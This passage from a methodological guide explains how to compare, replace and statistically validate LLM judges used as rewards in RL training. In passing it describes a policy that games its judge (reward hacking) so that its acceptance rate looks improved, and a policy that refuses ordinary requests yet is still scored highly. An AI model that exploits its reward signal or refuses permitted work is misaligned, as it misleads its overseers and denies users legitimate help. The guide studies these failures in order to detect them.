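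No single correction would work for all of *QUBRIC*'s tests. On a shopping benchmark, the two judges' scores for the same training configurations differed by less than 1.3 points. The judges had also agreed closely on individual criteria in an earlier check (kappa of 0.83), so close agreement on one set of verdicts didn't guarantee similar scores on another test.

An update can also leave a judge unable to tell most outputs apart. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a reviewer of proposals, it gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Choosing a new top 30% at random would have changed about 70%.

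In GRPO training, such a judge would waste much of the computation. If each of eight replies independently had a 93% chance of getting the same common score, all eight would tie in 56% of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a related result for rewards that combine a judge's score with a test of whether the output works. If the judge gives every reply in a group the same score, the combined reward ranks the replies by the test alone. Recalibrating the judge's scores wouldn't separate replies that had tied.

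A newer or larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. Yang, Hou and Yang compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of judgments. Only two of the 18 upgrades were clear improvements after correction for multiple tests, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before.

A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's answers changed over time, although Anthropic says it doesn't update the weights behind an existing model name. One bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so an average score could have hidden the change. The paper recommends recording the model's name and the date of each test, and regularly repeating some fixed questions.

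### Judges that age without changing

A judge can become less accurate because the text it reads has changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and notes that new user behaviour or new kinds of cases can cause it.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (ICLR 2026), Singh, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three models as judges, using three training methods and answers from older, weaker models. They then tested the judges on answers from newer, stronger models. The main questions were difficult mathematics problems, of which the older models solved 17% to 26% and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one in both presentation orders.

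All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop could be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. A fairer test of whether judges go out of date is to compare judges trained on old answers with judges trained on new ones, using the same new pairs. The judges trained on new answers were more accurate in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

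The refreshed judges still handled older answers fairly well, ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on those answers. Updating an existing judge with new answers gave much of the benefit of training one from scratch, and nearly all of it for two of the three models.

These results come from fine-tuned judges and questions with known answers, so they may not apply to a general model prompted to assess empathy. But training changes the policy's replies, which can make a judge outdated in a similar way, and much faster.

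### Connecting results from the old and new judges

Before replacing a judge, a developer can have the old and new judges score the same saved outputs to see how their scores differ. The sample should include outputs from the starting policy and from several points in training, because the judges may differ more on some versions of the policy than on others. It should also contain complete rollout groups, so that the developer can check whether the new judge ranks the replies differently or produces more ties. Having the old judge score the outputs twice shows how much of the disagreement is noise.

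Suppose the old judge scored earlier outputs $A$, and the new judge scores later outputs $B$. The apparent change has two parts:

$$J_{\text{new}}(B)-J_{\text{old}}(A)=\big[J_{\text{new}}(A)-J_{\text{old}}(A)\big]+\big[J_{\text{new}}(B)-J_{\text{new}}(A)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the judge, and the second is the change in the outputs' score under the new judge. On *QUBRIC*'s legal benchmark, the apparent fall of 12.7 points combines a 16.9-point fall from changing the judge with a 4.2-point gain from training.

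A jump in a reward curve can come from a change of judge. If the average reward rises from 0.62 to 0.71 when the judge changes, the developer can score the last batch before the change with both judges. If the new judge also gives that batch an average of 0.71, the policy hasn't improved. A chart of the run should show a break where the judge changed instead of one continuous line.

The developer should then restate earlier results under the new judge by rescoring the saved outputs of every policy in the comparison, including the starting policy. Rescoring is necessary because *QUBRIC*'s two benchmarks show that the change in scores on one test can't be used to adjust scores on another. The developer should also reset fixed cutoffs. *QUBRIC* trained only on questions where the starting policy met 20% to 50% of the criteria, and different questions would fall in that range under a stricter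 judge.

Comparing the two judges doesn't show which is more accurate, so some of the saved outputs should have human labels. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes rescoring a few labelled examples throughout an evaluation, mixed in with new outputs. The examples never change, so if their scores shift by more than the usual noise, the judge must have changed. If their scores hold steady while scores for new outputs fall, the system being tested has probably got worse.

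If the old judge is no longer available, the developer can't reproduce its verdicts but can still use the new judge to rescore any saved outputs. If the developer hosts a judge with downloadable weights, no provider can withdraw it, and the developer can keep running the old version for as long as earlier results matter.

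## Designing a judge comparison and stating its result

A judge ablation is an experiment that varies only the judge. Retraining and rescoring are both judge ablations, but they support different conclusions, so researchers should decide what they want to claim before choosing a design. A reviewer can start from a paper's claim and work out which experiment would be needed to support it.

### Start from the claim

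Suppose a developer has trained a supportive chatbot with one judge and wants to say that the improvement "doesn't depend on the judge". This could mean that other judges would also score the chatbot above the model it started from, which the developer can test by having those judges rescore both. It could also mean that training with another judge would have produced an equally good chatbot, which the developer can test only by retraining. Or it could mean that a new training method beats an older one whichever judge supplies the reward, in which case the developer has to train a model with each method under every judge.

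A testable claim specifies the conversations, the measure and the length of training. An example is the claim that, after 400 training steps, policies trained with a small judge score at most 1 point lower on a fixed set of 500 conversations than policies trained with a large one. The developer should also decide in advance which version of each policy to compare. Comparing the best version from one judge's run with the last version from the other's would favour the first judge.

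Settings that seem unrelated to the judge, such as the limit on answer length, can change the result of a judge comparison. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five judges and the same rubrics. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, all five policies beat the untrained model on HealthBench, scoring 0.296 to 0.339 against 0.257. On a subset of 1,000 questions with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, and 97% of its answers hit the limit. A reader who saw only the second test would conclude that this judge had made the model worse.

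On the same subset, adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run raised its score by 0.018. The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 differed by only 0.021, so how the developer handles length can matter almost as much as the choice of judge.

### Choose judges that differ in known ways

If two judges differ in both size and family, either could explain a difference between the policies trained with them. Using a large and a small model from each of two families helps separate the two. Parameter count is only a rough guide to strength, so it is better to measure each candidate judge's errors on the starting policy's replies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did before choosing their weak and strong judges.

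The judges should also have different biases. In the human check for *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly credited 25 of 100 criteria and wrongly rejected none, while the Claude judges' errors were almost all wrong rejections. If a lenient judge and a strict one train similar policies, that is better evidence that the choice of judge doesn't matter than if two lenient judges do. For dialogue, it might be useful to pair a judge that favours long, reassuring replies with one that penalises them.

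A comparison should also include at least one training judge from outside the policy's model family, because a judge's hidden traits can pass to the policy through its scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a clear effect when the judge and the policy were the same model, but an effect close to zero on average when they came from different families.

At least one evaluation judge should come from a model family that was not used in training, including to write the rubrics or the example conversations. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses Qwen3-8B as the training judge and Qwen3-32B as the evaluation judge. It describes the result as generalisation to a separate judge, although both models come from the same family.

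### Build a table of training judges by evaluation judges

Researchers can combine retraining and rescoring in one table, with a row for each policy and a column for each evaluation judge. The scores here are invented.

| Training judge | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 60 | 60 |
| Judge A | 80 | 70 |
| Judge B | 72 | 78 |

The two policies gained 20 and 18 points under their own training judges, an average of 19. Under each other's judges, they gained 10 and 12, an average of 11. So on average, 11 of the 19 points transfer to the other judge, and 8 are specific to the judge that supplied the reward.

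With $k$ judges, let $g_{ij}$ be the gain that judge $j$ gives the policy trained with judge $i$. The transferred gain $T$ and the judge-specific gain $S$ are

$$T=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}g_{ij},\qquad S=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i g_{ii}-T$$

Comparisons within a column are the safest because the same judge gives all the scores. Judges A and B each score their own policy 8 points above the other one. These gaps don't depend on how strict each judge is, but they do depend on how much of the scale it uses. One remedy is to divide each judge's gains by the spread of its scores for the starting policy's replies.

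Comparing the row averages shows which judge trained the better policy overall. In this example both rows average 75, so neither did. But a researcher who evaluated only with judge A would report that judge A trains better policies by 8 points, and one who evaluated only with judge B would report the opposite.

Adding a third column, scored by a judge that wasn't used to train any of the policies, avoids this problem and requires only rescoring. Liu, Harrington and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score all five of their policies on HealthBench, although it had also been the training judge for one of them. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, didn't require an evaluation judge. Mean accuracy on it over five seeds ranged from 0.345 to 0.406 depending on the training judge, so the choice of training judge affected the policies.

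### A gain that transfers may still not be real

Suppose people rate the starting policy 60 and both trained policies 64, using the same scale as the judges. Then only 4 of the 11 transferred points are improvements that people notice. The other 7 come from errors that both judges share, such as overrating a warm closing line. The original 19 points would be 4 points of real gain, 7 of shared error and 8 specific to the training judge.

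The table of judges' scores can't separate the 4 from the 7, because both appear in every column. Another judge that shares the error can't separate them either, as happened when GPT-4.1 gave high scores to the policy that refused ordinary requests.

The 8 judge-specific points aren't necessarily false either. Judge A might reward a real quality that judge B doesn't, such as remembering what the user said several turns earlier.

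A gain can also transfer from the training judge to the evaluation judges because they share a rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare science answers without the rubric, the policy trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6% of the time against the untrained model, and this was the best result of their four main runs. At least one evaluation judge should therefore score the replies without seeing the training rubric.

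*ActReview* (2026) trains a model to write peer reviews. GPT-5.4 helped prepare the training data and rubrics, supplied part of the reward and evaluated the results, so the researchers also had Claude, which had played no part in training, and human annotators judge the same 200 cases. GPT-5.4, Claude and the annotators all favoured the trained model over each of three alternatives. The paper concludes only that this agreement "reduces the likelihood" that the gains are mainly an artifact of GPT-5.4's preferences.

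### How many training runs a comparison needs

Two runs with the same judge can end with different scores by chance. If each judge trains $n$ policies with different seeds, and scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval for the difference between two judges' averages is the observed difference plus or minus

$$t\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The factor $t$ widens the interval because $s$ is estimated from only a few runs. With three seeds per judge, $t$ is 2.78, so a standard deviation of 1 point gives an interval of ±(2.78 × 1 × 0.816), or about ±2.3 points.

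| Seeds per judge | 95% interval when the standard deviation is 1 point |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±4.3 |
| 3 | ±2.3 |
| 5 | ±1.5 |
| 9 | ±1.0 |

Three seeds would be enough to confirm the 8-point gaps in the invented table, but not a 2-point difference between judges. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about nine seeds per judge, or 18 training runs for two judges.

A standard deviation of 1 point is realistic for some tasks but not others. *QLPO* (2026) reports 0.5 and 0.7 points for two models trained with GRPO, averaged over five benchmarks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one configuration, two scoring near 76 and the third 68.7. Their standard deviation of about 4 would widen the three-seed interval to more than ±9 points. The paper recommends repeating the basic configuration before running comparisons. Neither study trained a dialogue policy, so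 a dialogue team would need to measure its own variation.

Detecting a difference reliably takes more runs than the table suggests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that when the standard deviation is about 5 points, confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per condition, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. By the same calculation, a 1-point difference takes 16 seeds per condition when the standard deviation is 1 point. With nine, the interval would exclude zero only if the observed difference were at least slightly above 1 point, and chance would often make it smaller.

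The standard deviation in these formulas has to be calculated across separate training runs. Variation between checkpoints of one run, or between test questions, doesn't measure how much results differ from one training run to another. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, state that the intervals for their single runs reflect variation from the choice of questions, not from the randomness of training.

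Adding test conversations can't replace adding seeds. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate variation between runs from variation between test items. If every run has its own sample of $m$ conversations, and scores for single conversations have variance $v$, the standard error of the difference between two judges is

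$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(s^2+\frac{v}{m}\right)}$$

where $s$ is now the variation between runs alone. Suppose $s$ is 1 point and single conversations vary with a standard deviation of 20. Three seeds and 400 conversations give a standard error of 1.15. Raising the number of conversations to 10,000 lowers it to 0.83, but doubling the seeds to six lowers it slightly further, to 0.82.

Using the same seeds for both judges sometimes narrows the uncertainty in the difference between them. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares two training methods in mathematics using seeds 0, 1 and 2 for each. With the smaller of its two models, one method outperformed the other by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Treating the runs as unrelated gives an interval of about ±1.2 around the average difference, while comparing them seed by seed gives about ±0.4. Pairing helps only if a seed that does well under one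 condition also tends to do well under the other, and runs that share a seed but use different judges may diverge after the first few updates.

### Finding no difference isn't showing equality

A developer who wants to switch to a cheaper judge hopes that nothing will change, and may be tempted to treat the lack of a clear difference as evidence that the judges are equivalent. With three seeds per judge, a difference of 0.3 points and an interval from −2.0 to 2.6, the experiment has found no clear difference, but it hasn't ruled out a loss of 2 points, which might be too much. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) rejects this inference in advance for its tests of compressed models: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

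To show equivalence, researchers first state a margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. Researchers can then claim equivalence if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin, as Knopov and Shvai explain. The interval is 90% because the method combines two 5% tests, one for each direction. These invented results use a margin of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1.

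| Seeds per judge | Observed difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | −2.0 to 2.6 | −1.4 to 2.0 | Undecided |
| 25 | 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 0.8 | Equivalent within 1 point |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Different, but equivalent within 1 point |

Small studies almost never pass this test. Knopov and Shvai revisited a comparison of two ways of training an image model, with two runs per method. The results were within 0.006 of each other, inside the margin of 0.01, but the test didn't show equivalence. They estimate that an experiment of that size would show equivalence about 3% of the time. An 80% chance would take twelve runs per method, even if the two methods were identical.

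To show that two equally good dialogue judges give results within 1 point of each other, the usual formula calls for about 18 seeds per judge if the standard deviation is 1. With a margin of 2 points, five or six are enough. If the developer only needs to show that the cheaper judge is no more than 1 point worse, about 13 are enough. Many teams can't run even that many, and they should report the interval and leave the question open. *MICA*, the most relevant comparison for dialogue, had only three seeds per judge for each starting policy, which is few for ruling out small differences.

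A reasonable margin depends on the size of the gain from training. A margin of one point is small compared with a gain of 11, but it is more than half of what the *QUBRIC* policy trained with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained on hard requests.

### Correct the judge's scores with human ratings

People can't rate every conversation, but they can rate a random sample and show how far the judge is off. The method, prediction-powered inference, estimates the average human rating as

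$$\hat\theta=\bar H+\lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{all}}-\bar J_{\text{rated}})$$

where $\bar H$ is people's average rating of the sample, $\bar J_{\text{rated}}$ is the judge's average for the same sample and $\bar J_{\text{all}}$ is its average for all the conversations. The weight $\lambda$ is close to 1 for an accurate judge and close to 0 for one whose scores reveal little about people's ratings. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 conversations an average of 78. For 50 of them, its average is 77 and people's is 66. With $\lambda=1$, the corrected average for all 1,000 is 66 + 78 − 77 = 67.

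*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a simulated example in which a judge's bias hides a real improvement. A developer changes the instructions of an interview coach to make its feedback plainer and shorter. The true gain is 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favours long feedback and scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. Correcting the judge's scores with 15 human ratings for each version gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

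The judge and the human rater agreed closely in this example (an intraclass correlation of 0.83), so an agreement check alone would have reassured the developer. But a judge that agrees closely with a human on individual replies can still favour one of the two systems. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90.

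**How much the judge adds.** If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings, $n$ human ratings combined with $N$ judge scores are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

human ratings. With 50 ratings, 1,000 conversations and $\rho^2=0.4$, the result is 81. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best judge in the role-play study with the basic prompt, reached only 0.27 overall and about zero on model-written replies.

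**Every policy needs its own ratings.** Training can change how often the judge is wrong, so a correction based on the judge's errors on the starting policy may not be right for the trained ones. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of good replies might accept 30% of bad ones at first and a different share after training.

| Policy | Truly good replies | Bad replies the judge accepts | Replies the judge accepts overall |
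|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40% | 30% | 54% |
| Policy that improved | 60% | 30% | 66% |
| Policy that exploits the judge | 40% | 50% | 66% |

The judge accepts 66% of responses from each trained policy, so its acceptance rate doesn't distinguish them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting yes-or-no verdicts by subtracting the rate at which the judge accepts bad responses from the overall share it accepts, then dividing by the difference between its acceptance rates for good and bad responses. With the starting policy's error rates, this gives (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 60% for both trained policies, so the policy that learned to exploit the judge would appear to have improved by 20 points.

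Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but appeared 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large judged the answers. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the apparent deficit to 33.0 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but greatly overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of picking the correction with the most favourable result.

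**How many ratings to collect.** Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human ratings per condition and recommends at least 30. That is enough to keep the method stable, but not to make its estimates precise. With 30 ratings per policy, a standard deviation of 20 points and a judge with $\rho^2=0.4$, the interval on the difference between two policies is about ±8 points. That could confirm a gain of 11 points, but not a 2-point difference between policies trained with different judges. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, it takes about 200 labels to estimate a single policy's success rate to within 5 percentage points.

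Good ratings also cost money. Chang and colleagues paid $3,600 for three people to label 200 sets of instructions. In their early trials, the annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.273. Better training materials and a qualification test raised it to 0.593.

The rated conversations must be a random sample and should exclude any that the developer used to tune the judge's prompt. Raters shouldn't know which policy wrote a reply. In a retraining comparison, the sample should cover every run, because 100 ratings of one run don't show how a run with a different seed would turn out.

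### Match the sentence to the design

A paper should give each judge's exact version, prompt and settings. It should also state the number of training runs, the source of its intervals, and how the researchers chose the conversations that people rated. A reader can then check the conclusion against the design. The numbers in the table come from the invented examples.

| Design | Strongest sentence it permits | Sentences it doesn't permit |
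|---|---|---|
| The training judge scores its own policy | "The policy learned to score higher with judge A." | "The policy became more empathetic." |
| A judge from the same family rescores the policy | "The gain also appears under a related model." | "An independent judge confirmed the gain." |
| Judges from other families rescore the policy and its starting point | "The gain isn't confined to judge A or its family." | "There was no reward hacking." "Training with judge B would have worked as well." |
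| Retraining with one run per judge | "One run with each judge scored 72 and 70." | "Judge A trains better policies." "The choice of judge doesn't matter." |
| Retraining with several seeds, where the 95% interval includes zero | "We found no clear difference, and the data are compatible with anything from −2.0 to 2.6 points." | "The two judges are equivalent." |
| Retraining with several seeds, where the 90% interval lies inside a margin set in advance | "According to judge C, policies trained with judges A and B are equivalent within 1 point on this test." | "Any judge would do." "People would find the policies equally good." |
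| Full table of training judges by evaluation judges | "On average, 11 of the 19 points transfer to the other judge." | "The policies really improved by 11 points." |
| Human ratings of the starting policy and one trained policy | "People rated this policy 4 points higher on these conversations." | "Training with judge A reliably produces this gain." |
| Retraining with several seeds and human ratings from every run, where the interval excludes zero | "In this set-up, people rated policies trained with judge A higher than those trained with judge B." | "Judge A is the better training judge for other policies, rubrics or longer runs." |
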